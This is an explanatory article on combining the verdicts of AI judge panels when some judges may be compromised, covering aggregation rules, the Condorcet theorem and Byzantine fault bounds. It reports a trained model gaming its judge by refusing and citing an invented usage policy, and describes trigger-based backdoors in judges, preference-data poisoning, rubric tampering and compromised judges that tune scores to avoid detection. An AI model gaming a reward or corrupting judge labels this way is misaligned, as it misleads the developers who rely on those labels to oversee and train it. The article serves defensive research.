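# Combining the verdicts of AI judges when some of them may be compromised

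## AI judges, panels and the rules that combine them

An AI judge, or AI labeler, is a language model that assesses a piece of output, usually another model's, and returns a verdict that a developer can use as a label. Developers use these labels to test and train models. They often have a panel of several judges assess the same item. They then need an aggregation rule, which is a fixed procedure that turns the panel's verdicts on an item into one label or score, such as a majority vote or an average. The choice of rule matters much more when an attacker may control some of the judges than when the judges merely make mistakes, because the rule determines how far the compromised judges can move the label.

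### What a judge does

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI judges and attacks carried out through them, sorts judging by how many candidates the model receives at once. Given one candidate, the judge makes an absolute assessment, such as a score from 0 to 10 or a category like "safe" or "unsafe". Given two, it picks the better one. Given more, it ranks them or selects the best. The developer writes the criteria into the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and a short program then extracts the score from the judge's reply.

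Testing is the most visible use of AI judges. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, used one Claude model to grade another's answers to 1,350 pairs of politically opposed requests. It also used an AI model to review about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behavior. Human graders would need a long time to do this work. A wrong verdict in testing misleads the developer about the model, but errors are more serious in training, where they change the model itself.

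### How verdicts enter training

The standard route goes back to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, who called it reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They wanted a model that avoids harmful answers without human labels for harm. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A model writes two responses to a prompt that invites harmful behavior.
2. A judge model receives the prompt, both responses and a written principle, in the form of a multiple-choice question, and picks the response that fits the principle better.
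3. The picks, over many prompts, make up a preference dataset. (Bai and colleagues mixed in human picks for helpfulness.)
4. The developer trains a preference model, or reward model, on this dataset, so that it can give any single response a score.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model in training writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

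Human views about harm enter this process only through a list of around ten principles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ for prompt $x$, with an AI proxy $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. Any gap between the two probabilities can pass into the reward model and from there into the trained model. The practice has continued beyond the original method. In announcing a new constitution for Claude, the document that sets out the values it wants its models to have, Anthropic writes that Claude ranks possible responses and that these rankings can be used to train later versions.

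Some developers skip the reward model and use the judge's score directly as the reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, did this with judges that score a response from 0 to 9. They used the expected score $\sum_x x\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the judge gives to score $x$, because it separates responses more finely than a single digit. They write that reward models and AI judges remain the main source of supervision for tasks whose answers can't be checked mechanically, as answers in math and code often can.

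In their experiment, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned to refuse the request, cite a usage policy it had made up, and add a note saying that the refusal was appropriate. The judge used in training rated these responses highly. The strategy also worked on the much larger model whose labels had trained that judge, and on GPT-4.1, which preferred the small model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. No attacker had tampered with any of these judges. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the judge overrates, so the trained model can learn to exploit an error that the judge makes consistently.

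### From one judge to a panel

The choice of judge strongly affects the trained model. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model five times with the same grading rubrics and a different judge each time. The five models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, against 0.257 before training. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was about half the improvement from training with the best judge.

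The panel entered the field as an answer to the weaknesses of a single judge in testing. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, worked at the AI company Cohere when the usual judge was GPT-4. They had two complaints about it, cost and favoritism: models tend to prefer their own outputs, and GPT-4 as judge ranked another version of GPT-4 second where human votes had put it fourth. It was also touchy about wording. On one set of questions its agreement with human graders moved between 0.518 and 0.725 as the prompt changed. (The measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement; 1 is perfect.)

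Their replacement, the Panel of LLM Evaluators or PoLL, consisted of three smaller models from three companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each judged separately. In the question-answering experiments the judges received a correct reference answer and checked whether the output contained it, with these results:

| Question set | GPT-4 alone | Best panel member alone | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
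| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 throughout, at between a seventh and an eighth of the price. It did only slightly better than its own best member, and did worse on HotpotQA. The more solid argument for the panel seems to be that the best member was not always the same model, and a developer without human labels to compare against would not know which one to pick.

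Verga and colleagues used a majority vote for right-or-wrong verdicts. For scores from 1 to 5 they used the mean, since three judges often produce no clear majority, and they said other functions could also work well. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) agree that a single judge is a single point of failure, but they criticize the panel literature for using the mean without justifying it or explaining what happens when a member fails badly.

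Evidence on plain pooling is mixed even without an attacker. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which tests judges on the work of research and coding agents, reports consistent but diminishing returns from majority voting. In the medical experiment of *Judging the Judges*, models trained with each of two judges alone scored 0.296 and 0.338, while a model trained with the judges' averaged ratings scored 0.307, so averaging mostly diluted the better judge's ratings. When the researchers kept the same judges and the averaging but excluded from the training update the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347, higher than with either judge alone.

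### Five rules on one set of scores

Suppose seven judges, A to G, score one answer from 0 to 10, and the developer accepts any answer that gets 6 or more. The scores are:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose also that F and G are the largest models on the panel, so the developer gives each three votes under any rule that weights votes.

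| Rule | Definition | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Each judge accepts or rejects; the side with more judges wins | 5 to 2 | accept |
| Mean | The sum of the scores divided by their number | 5.57 | reject |
| Median | The middle score after sorting | 6 | accept |
| Trimmed mean | The mean after removal of an equal number of scores at each end (here one) | 6.2 | accept |
| Weighted vote | A vote in which each judge counts in proportion to its weight | 5 to 6 | reject |

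Three rules accept the answer and two reject it. The disagreement comes almost entirely from judge G. Change its 0 to a 6 and the mean rises to 6.43, the weighted vote swings to 8 against 3, and all five rules accept. The median does not move at all. (Judges that rank three or more answers need a further family of rules, ranked voting, which combines whole orderings.)

### The Condorcet jury theorem

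The classical reason to expect more from seven judges than from one is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a majority vote between two alternatives, one of them correct. In the modern form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it has two conditions:

- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is greater than one half.
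- **Independence:** whether one voter is right carries no information about whether the others are.

Under these conditions the probability of a correct majority increases with the number of voters $n$ (for odd $n$, which rules out ties) and approaches 1. The probability itself is a binomial sum:

$$P(\text{majority correct}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

For seven judges that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is correct if at least four of them are:

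| Judges that are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| 7 | 21.0% |
| 6 | 36.7% |
| 5 | 27.5% |
| 4 | 11.5% |
| 4 or more | 96.7% |
| 3 or fewer | 3.3% |

If independent judges are each right 80% of the time, a single judge would mislabel about 2,000 of 10,000 items, and a majority vote of seven would mislabel about 333. Three judges would reach 89.6% accuracy, five 94.2% and nine 98.0%, so each added pair improves accuracy by less than the one before. A majority vote helps only if the judges are each right more than half the time. Seven independent judges that are each right 40% of the time give a correct majority only 29% of the time, which is worse than using one of them.

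Independence is the condition that causes trouble in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who never communicate can still fail to be independent, because shared evidence, concepts and methods make their errors coincide. Language models have many such influences in common, including overlapping training text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found roughly the same for 32. The 96.7% is therefore a reference case for independent judges, and a developer should not expect a real panel to reach it.

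### Random error, shared bias and attacker control

A panel has $n$ judges, of which $f$ are compromised, meaning that an attacker controls their verdicts on some or all items. The remaining $n - f$ judges are honest, which means only that no attacker chooses their verdicts. An honest judge can be wrong as often as any other.

Condorcet's theorem deals with random error. Some judges score an answer too high and others too low, for unrelated reasons, so their errors tend to cancel when the scores are averaged. If the errors are independent and center on the true score, averaging seven judges cuts the typical error to $1/\sqrt{7}$, or about 38%, of a single judge's. Acharya and colleagues find the mean statistically optimal for errors of this kind.

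Combining verdicts does not remove a bias that all the judges share. Suppose that all seven judges in the example give long answers an extra point. For a long answer, the mean rises from 5.57 to 6.57, the median from 6 to 7 and the trimmed mean from 6.2 to 7.2, and the mean now accepts an answer that it rejected before. Adding more judges with the same bias would not help. Shared bias may well be the larger problem for AI judges. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. Pooling verdicts helps most with noise, and on this account AI judges have less of it.

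Attacker control differs from both because someone chooses the errors, for instance by tampering with a judge's training or planting instructions in the text it reads. The attacker can choose which items to misjudge, in which direction and by how much, and can leave the judge accurate on everything else. A single verdict is not enough to identify the cause. Judge G's 0 could come from an attacker or from a formatting fault, since some scoring programs record a zero when they cannot read a judge's reply. Acharya and colleagues found that as many as 33% of replies were unreadable, for their smallest judge on multilingual prompts.

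A rule that handles one of these problems can fail on another. The median is barely affected by G's 0 but passes on the shared length bias in full. The mean is the best of the rules for well-behaved random error, but G alone pulls it below the acceptance line. When votes are weighted, an attacker's influence depends on which judges are compromised as well as how many. If G is the only compromised judge, then $f = 1$ and $n = 7$, and the attacker holds one vote in seven under an ordinary majority vote but three in eleven under the weighted vote. Those three votes are enough to turn an 8-to-3 acceptance into a 5-to-6 rejection.

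## Specifying the attacker and the damage to be prevented

An aggregation rule can protect a panel of judges only when an attacker controls some of them but not all. Any claim that a rule is safe therefore depends on an attacker model, which is a written statement of what the compromised judges can do. The developer also has to say what damage would matter. Label accuracy averaged over all items is a poor measure of damage, although it is the obvious one.

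Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their survey and reviewed 45, of which eight deal with attacks on AI judges. In six of the eight, the attacker manipulates a judge already in use through the text it reads, for instance by planting instructions, emoji or short stock phrases. In one case, optimized text made judges pick the attacker's response in 89% to 99% of attempts. In the other two works, the attacker acts earlier, by poisoning the judge's training data or editing the rubric, the written criteria that the judge applies. Both attacks can produce a judge that still does well on ordinary tests, which makes them harder for a panel to handle.

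### What a compromised judge can do

A compromised judge may be wrong on every item, or only on items with a trigger, a feature of the input that switches it from normal to attacker-chosen verdicts. A judge that is always wrong is easy to detect, because an uncompromised judge that is right 80% of the time would get ten test items in a row wrong only about once in ten million tries. But if the attacker makes that judge give wrong verdicts only when a trigger is present, and the trigger occurs in one item in 200, its accuracy falls from 80% to 79.6%, which no ordinary test would pick up.

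Compromised judges may also act separately or together. If two judges each lie about an independently chosen random 1% of 10,000 items, they will both lie about roughly one item. If they lie about the same 1%, they will both lie about 100. They can do this without communicating, because each judge can recognize a shared trigger in the item itself.

What the attacker knows also matters. In the earlier example, the developer accepted an answer if its mean score was at least 6, and judges A to F gave scores that add up to 39. If G is compromised and the attacker wants a rejection, a score of 0 is enough. An attacker who knows the rule and the other six scores can work out that a 2 is also enough, since 41/7 is 5.86, and a 2 looks less odd than a 0. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) draws similar distinctions for attacks on training data.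 The attacker in that paper may know all or part of the dataset, and may or may not know the architecture of the reward model. For a panel, it seems prudent to assume that the attacker knows the rule, since only a handful of rules are in common use. Whether the attacker can also see the other judges' reports depends on how the developer runs the panel.

The last thing to specify is the attacker's aim. Some attackers want to make the labels worse in general, while others care about one kind of item and would prefer the rest to stay accurate. Wu and colleagues study attacks that promote or demote a chosen response, such as vaccine information in answers about an infectious disease. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), the attacker reverses labels only for pairs on a chosen topic, so that the reward model learns wrong preferences on that topic.

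A developer who assumes the worst on all four points is assuming Byzantine faults, a term from distributed computing for failures in which a component can behave in any way. A guarantee under that assumption is the most reassuring, but it also requires the most judges. Weaker assumptions can be reasonable, but the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker is stronger than assumed.

Even the strongest compromised judge can only choose verdicts and cannot rewrite the items. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) consider an annotator with the same limit, who can set the preference label but can't change the prompt or the two responses. They call this arguably the most realistic scenario. Many poisoning experiments let the attacker do more than set labels, so their results apply to panels only if the attacker can also supply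 some of the text.

### A judge that is wrong only on a trigger

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the main demonstration of a triggered judge in *BadJudge*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, as a judge on 100,000 examples from Feedback-Collection, a dataset of answers scored from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of the examples in their main experiments. They also trained a second model, representing the attacker's own product, to put the trigger into every answer. This model answered 80 prompts from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and the judge scored the answers. The attacker therefore controlled both the judge and the text that triggered it.

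They used three kinds of trigger: a rare word ("cf"), a writing style and a sentence structure. They also varied the attacker's access to the judge's training data:

- **Web poisoning:** the attacker writes some of the inputs, for example by posting text that a later crawl collects, but cannot set their scores. The attacker therefore plants the trigger in answers good enough to earn a 5 honestly.
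- **Malicious annotator:** the attacker writes inputs and also sets their scores.
- **Weight poisoning:** the attacker also picks which examples to poison, as someone could who trains a judge and uploads it for others to download.

The mean score of the attacker's answers changed as follows, from a clean judge to a poisoned one:

| Access | Rare word | Style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
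| Web poisoning | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Malicious annotator | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Weight poisoning | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

With full access, the attack works for every trigger. The evidence for web poisoning is much weaker. The 20% score inflation that Tong and colleagues describe is the rise of about one point on a five-point scale in the first cell. The other two triggers did not help the attacker, and even with the rare word only one answer in 80 got a 5.

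The most quoted result from *BadJudge* is that poisoning 1% of the training data triples the attacker's score. This holds when the trigger is a rare word and the attacker has full access. The size of the effect is a little uncertain, because the main text gives a rise from 1.4 to 4.6, while a table in the appendix gives 2.03 to 4.54, which is closer to doubling. In both versions, the judge gave the top score to more than three quarters of the attacker's answers.

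Such an attack is hard to notice when the judge's clean accuracy, its accuracy on items without the trigger, doesn't fall. Tong and colleagues measured clean accuracy as exact agreement with GPT-4o-mini's scores. It was 42.5% before poisoning and 45.0% after the strongest rare-word attack, so a developer who compared the two figures would have seen a slight improvement. Some other attacks would have been easier to notice, because clean accuracy fell to 25.0% with the sentence-structure trigger at full access, and from 45.0% to 22.5% in the appendix table for 1% poisoning. These figures are noisy, since each of the 80 answers is worth 1.25 points, and the 42.5% accuracy before poisoning was already poor.

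A better example is their attack on a guard model, a small judge that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. Poisoning 10% of its training data raised the share of unsafe prompts it labeled safe (the attack's success rate) from 45.0% to 82.9%, while its accuracy on clean data went from 92.72% to 92.74%. Any rule that weights judges by their record would also give such a judge full weight.

Tong and colleagues found a partial defense, which is to average the weights of two judges fine-tuned from the same base model, one for scores and one for pairwise choices. Both judges were poisoned, but averaging diluted the association with the trigger. The attacker's mean score fell from 4.90 to 1.62, no answer got a 5, and clean accuracy rose to 53.8%. Merging helped much less in pairwise judging, where the attacker's answers won 95.0% of comparisons before merging and 58.8% after, compared with 22.5% under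 a clean judge. It also failed to undo web poisoning (2.33 before merging, 2.38 after). Because the method needs models with a common base, a developer can't use it to merge a panel drawn from several companies. Filtering the inputs looks even less effective, since a filter for out-of-place words flagged 94% of the answers with the rare word but also 83% of those without it.

### How many wrong labels it takes

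A judge that gives false verdicts only when a trigger is present produces few wrong labels, but work from 2023 and 2024 suggested that a few can do harm. *GREAT* (2025) summarizes that work as showing that poisoning 1% to 5% of preference data is enough to steer a model, and *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that needed only 0.5%.

Two older experiments show the kinds of attack behind such figures. Wu and colleagues used a dataset of 30,000 safety comparisons. They took the response that a clean reward model scored lowest and flipped the labels of the pairs whose losing response most resembled it. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) rewrote preferred responses to mention a name such as Tesla, added a trigger sentence to the prompts, and trained 22 models on the result.

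Kusaka and colleagues started from a known attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer answers. They computed a smaller set of flips that should in theory produce the same reward model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes training a model on preference pairs, 10% of which favored a response with a negative stance toward AI. All of these recent experiments except Wu and colleagues' used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

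| Experiment | What the attacker changes | Share of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, reward model | labels | 0.3% | 100% success in promoting the target response |
| Wu and colleagues, trained model | labels | 1% and 5% | model gives the target response 93% and 99% of the time |
| Fu and colleagues | text and trigger | 3% | success from under 1% to about 81%, depending on the model |
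| Kusaka and colleagues | labels | 3.5% to 4.6% | answers 27% to 127% longer |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | text | 10% | success on new prompts rose in both models |

The share of wrong labels needed to do damage varies. The 0.3% result, about 90 labels out of 30,000, comes from a single run, and Wu and colleagues attribute it to the dataset, which contains relatively few distinct prompts and responses. The target therefore has many near-copies, and flipping their labels is very effective. In two of their three simulated robot tasks, flipping 10% of the labels gave the attack a success rate of only a little over 50%.

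In the 2026 experiment at 10%, both models learned to rank the attacker's response higher in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, and the attack also succeeded more often on new prompts. Both models still improved on the ordinary benchmark, so the developer would not have detected the attack from that score.

Fu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the effect rises linearly with the share. The fitted line implies that small amounts of poison have little effect, although Fu and colleagues interpret the result as showing that even a small amount matters.

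For Llama 3 8B and the word "Tesla", each extra percentage point of poisoned data made the word about four times as frequent, but with 1% of the data poisoned, the model would still use it in only about one answer in 400.

Theoretical results are similar for attackers who add new pairs to a dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites the analysis in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) as showing that such an attacker may need to add many pairs.

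Which labels are wrong can matter as much as how many. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, make this precise for DPO with a simplified, log-linear model. Let $v_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in pair $i$, and let $\beta$ be the DPO setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Flipping the label of pair $i$ shifts that pair's gradient, its contribution to the direction of training, by exactly

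$$\beta v_i$$

The shift is the same at every stage of training, so anyone who holds the data can calculate in advance which flips would have the largest effect. Suppose 100 flips each shift the gradient by one unit. The shifts add up to about 10 units if their directions are unrelated, but to 100 units if an attacker picks flips that all shift the gradient in the same direction.

Yang and colleagues use the same fact for defense. They assume the attacker can flip at most $K$ labels and drop the $K$ pairs whose flips would do the most damage, without trying to guess which labels are false. This limits the attack but also discards some good data. Their guarantees cover only the log-linear case, and their tests on other models are small and preliminary.

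### Why average accuracy is the wrong target

The best evidence against relying on average accuracy comes from Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*. They changed only the rubric given to the judge, Qwen3-14B. An automated search rewrote the rubric many times and kept the versions that did at least as well as the original on a benchmark. From these they selected the version that agreed least with human labels in a separate target domain.

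In the most extreme case, which concerned harmlessness, accuracy on the benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6% while accuracy in the target domain fell from 82.6% to 54.7%. The altered rubrics didn't look suspicious either: in blind comparisons, human and AI raters tended to prefer them to the originals. (A majority vote of three judges recovered at most 3.7 points, since one rubric can mislead several judges at once.)

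The damage also carried over into training. Ding and colleagues trained some models on target-domain labels from the original rubrics and others on labels from the altered rubrics. When another AI model compared the answers, it chose those from the altered-rubric models only about 40% of the time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, concludes that strong benchmark performance no longer implies a trustworthy evaluation system.

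Two hypothetical panels that each label 10,000 items illustrate the problem. The first consists of the seven independent judges from the earlier example and mislabels about 333 items, scattered at random. The second mislabels only 100, but these are all the items on a topic the attacker chose. The second panel is more accurate on average, 99.0% against 96.7%. However, its wrong labels make up 1% of the data, the share at which the model trained by Wu and colleagues gave the attacker's response 93% of the time.

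### The wrong-label rate on the attacker's items

A better target is the wrong-label rate on the items an attacker would choose. Write $T$ for those items, $q$ for their share of the data, and $e(T)$ for the share of them that the panel labels wrongly. The average error is then

$$e = q\,e(T) + (1-q)\,e(\text{rest})$$

If $q$ is 1% and the attack raises $e(T)$ from 3.3% to 100%, while the error rate on the remaining items stays at 3.3%, the average error rises from 3.3% to 4.3%. A random test of 500 items would contain around five items from $T$ and have a sampling error of about 0.9 points, so the developer could easily miss the increase.

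The developer should therefore require $e(T)$ to stay below some limit for every set $T$ that the attacker model allows. If the attacker wants only general degradation, $T$ is the whole dataset and the requirement reduces to average accuracy. For narrower aims, the number of wrong labels in $T$ matters as well as the rate, because one wrong label on a rare topic is unlikely to change a model's behavior, while 90 near-copies may be enough.

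The developer doesn't know $T$. If the attacker is likely to target particular topics, the developer can measure the error on each topic separately and look at the worst one. This doesn't work for triggers, since any odd word or phrase could be one, and a model can also respond to triggers that weren't in its poisoned data. Fu and colleagues poisoned Llama 3 8B with prompts that gave the current year as 2024 or 2025. A reward model's score for the helpfulness of its answers fell from about 63 to 27 for those years, and to 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, neither of which appeared in the poisoned data.

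The developer therefore has to bound $e(T)$ for triggers without measuring it, by showing that an item keeps its correct label whatever the compromised judges report. Whether it does depends on the aggregation rule, the number of compromised judges and how many honest judges are right about that item, but not on the trigger itself.

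## How many compromised judges a majority vote can absorb

A majority vote gives an item the correct label, however the compromised judges vote, if more than half of all the judges are honest and label it correctly. With seven judges and a yes-or-no label, that means at least four honest judges. How often this happens depends on $f$, the number of compromised judges, and on how accurate the honest ones are.

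### If honest judges never err

Suppose that honest judges are always right. The $n - f$ honest judges then outvote the $f$ compromised ones whenever $n - f > f$, which for whole numbers means

$$n \ge 2f + 1$$

A majority vote can absorb one compromised judge out of three, two out of five, or three out of seven. Acharya and colleagues give the same limit for votes between two options, where the corrupted share must stay below one half.

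No rule that uses only the votes can beat this limit. Suppose that three of seven judges accept an answer, four reject it, and as many as four may be compromised. The three may be honest and the answer good, or the four may be honest and the answer bad. The votes are the same in both cases, so any such rule picks the wrong label in one of them. To do better, the developer needs other information about which judges to trust.

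### If honest judges sometimes err

Every mistake by an honest judge is a free vote for the attacker. Take seven judges again, with each honest judge right 80% of the time, and let the compromised judges always vote for the wrong label, which is the most harmful thing they can do on a yes-or-no question. Suppose also that honest errors are independent, which is generous given what Kohli found. The majority is correct only if at least four of the $7 - f$ honest judges are right:

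$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_{k=4}^{7-f} \binom{7-f}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{\,7-f-k}$$

The majority still needs four correct votes, but fewer judges can supply them as more are compromised. With two compromised judges, at least four of the five honest ones must be right. All five are right with probability $0.8^5$, or 32.8%, and exactly four are right with probability $5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2$, or 41.0%. The total is 73.7%. With three compromised judges, all four honest ones must be right, which has probability $0.8^4$, or 41.0%.

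| Compromised judges | Label correct whatever they do | Compromised judges decide the label | Label wrong whatever they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 90.1% | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 73.7% | 25.6% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 58.9% | 0.2% |

The second column gives the panel's accuracy when the compromised judges always vote wrong. The third gives the share of pivotal items, whose labels change if the compromised judges change their votes.

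A panel of seven judges with three compromised satisfies the $2f+1$ bound, but it mislabels 59% of the items the compromised judges attack when each honest judge is right 80% of the time. Picking one of the seven judges at random for each item would raise the share labeled correctly from 41% to 45.7% ($4/7 \times 80\%$). A panel of exactly $2f+1$ judges, $f$ of them compromised, labels an attacked item correctly only if every honest judge is right, which has probability $p^{f+1}$ for honest accuracy $p$. For seven judges to reach 95% with three compromised, each honest judge would need to be right 98.7% of the time.

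A larger panel helps if the compromised share is small enough. In a very large panel, the share of correct votes is close to $p(1 - f/n)$, and this exceeds one half only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

The limit on the share of compromised judges is one half if the honest judges are always right, 37.5% if they are right 80% of the time, 28.6% at 70% and 16.7% at 60%. Below the limit, the developer can restore the lost accuracy by adding judges. At 80% honest accuracy, getting back to 96.7% would take a panel of 11 if one member is compromised, 15 if two are, and 19 if three are. Each additional compromised judge therefore adds four members to the panel, that judge and three honest ones. If honest judges share their errors, the panel must be larger.

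These figures are the same whether or not the compromised judges can see the other votes, but seeing them makes it easier for those judges to stay hidden. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), which proposes a protocol for language models that must agree on a text, distinguishes attackers who submit blind from "rushing" attackers, who read the honest reports first. On a panel with two compromised judges, rushing attackers could vote wrong only on the 25.6% of attacked items where their votes change the verdict, and vote correctly on the rest. They would do as much damage as if they voted wrong on every attacked item, while being right at least 74.4% of the time, not far below an honest judge's 80%.

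### The Byzantine generals problem

Papers on groups of language models often quote a stricter requirement, $n \ge 3f+1$, which comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982).

Several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. The commanding general sends each of the others, his lieutenants, an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may tell different people different things. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

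If one of three generals may be a traitor, they can't guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Because the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack whenever he receives these two messages. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

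Lamport and colleagues extend the result to larger armies. If some method allowed $3f$ generals to cope with $f$ traitors, three generals could use it to cope with one traitor, by each simulating $f$ of the $3f$ generals. Since three generals cannot cope with one traitor, coping with $f$ traitors requires at least $3f+1$ generals.

With four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, the loyal ones can agree on a decision even if one of the four is a traitor. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received from the commander to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders he holds. If one lieutenant lies, each of the others still has two true copies of the order and one false one, so he follows the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three orders, so they at least make the same decision.

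The traitors do their damage by lying about what someone else said. If orders carry signatures that nobody can forge, the signatures expose a commander who issues conflicting orders, and the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are. This assumes that a general can tell when a message has failed to arrive. Yin, Martin and colleagues explain in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (2003) that the minimum is $3f+1$ servers in a network with no limit on delays. This minimum applies to their own system even though it uses cryptographic signatures.

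### Why a trusted aggregator needs fewer judges

On an ordinary panel, the judges don't have to agree among themselves, because each sends its verdict to a single program, run by the developer, that computes the label. A compromised judge can lie about the item, but it can't give different verdicts to different members or misreport another judge's vote. The honest judges therefore only need to outnumber the compromised ones, so $2f+1$ judges are enough to tolerate $f$ compromised ones.

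*Replication Management using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990), a tutorial on running a computer service in several copies, gives the same number. With $2f+1$ copies, a majority of the outputs are still correct after $f$ copies fail in a Byzantine way. If a failed copy simply stops and the others can detect this, $f+1$ copies are enough. A judge whose reply the scoring program can't read is a failure of this milder kind, as long as the program drops the reply instead of recording a zero.

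| What the faulty members can do | $f=1$ | $f=2$ | $f=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, in a way that others can detect | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Anything, with a trusted program counting the votes | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Anything, with members who must agree through unsigned messages | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Yin and colleagues built their system around the difference between the last two rows. It uses $3f+1$ general-purpose servers to agree on the order of requests, but only $2g+1$ of the more expensive application servers to carry them out, where $g$ is the number of faults among the application servers.

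The saving depends on being able to trust the program that counts the votes. If an attacker controls it, no number of judges will help. Replicated services traditionally run the vote counter alongside the client that needs the answer, so that it doesn't become a new single point of failure. A developer can do much the same by counting the votes on the machine that uses the labels. The stricter requirement applies again if the judges debate and announce a joint label, or if several organizations each run an aggregator and need identical results.

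It also returns if the judges can receive different versions of the item. When each judge fetches a web page separately, the server can show every judge something different, as a treacherous commander would. The developer can prevent this by fetching the page once and giving all the judges the same copy. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a similar precaution in a system where language models review proposed changes to cloud infrastructure. A trusted component collects the relevant data beforehand and gives each reviewer a read-only file containing the part that reviewer is allowed to see.

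### Where the analogy breaks down

Byzantine protocols guarantee agreement, but not the correct labels a developer wants. Lamport and colleagues point out that if an input device supplies a meaningless value, a solution to the generals problem ensures only that every processor uses the same meaningless value. In a modern example from He and Yu, an AI agent misreads a directory's name and orders the deletion of a database's only usable backups. A consensus protocol would carry out the command consistently on every machine.

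Lamport and colleagues also observe that a few traitors can sway a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, "in which case neither decision could be called bad." This is reasonable for generals choosing a plan, but a label can be wrong even when honest judges are divided over it. In the example with two compromised judges, the five honest ones favor the correct label by three to two on 20.5% of items, and the two attackers can turn all of these into errors.

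Honest judges also disagree with each other, unlike Schneider's working copies. Those copies are deterministic programs that produce the same output if they start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order, so a copy that disagrees with the majority must be faulty. Seven honest judges that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, all agree on only about 21% of items. A dissenting vote is therefore weak evidence that a judge is compromised, and the $2f+1$ bound's assumption that honest votes all agree doesn't hold.

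The two settings also differ in what $f$ counts. For machines, $f$ is the number that become faulty during some period. A judge with a trigger is faulty only on some items, so the developer must count compromised judges separately for each item. Acharya and colleagues define corruption this way, for each prompt-response pair.

Suppose that five of seven judges are compromised, but each responds to a different trigger. An item with one trigger then activates only one of them, and the panel labels it correctly 90.1% of the time. But an attacker who can put all five triggers into one text controls a majority of the votes, and therefore the label.

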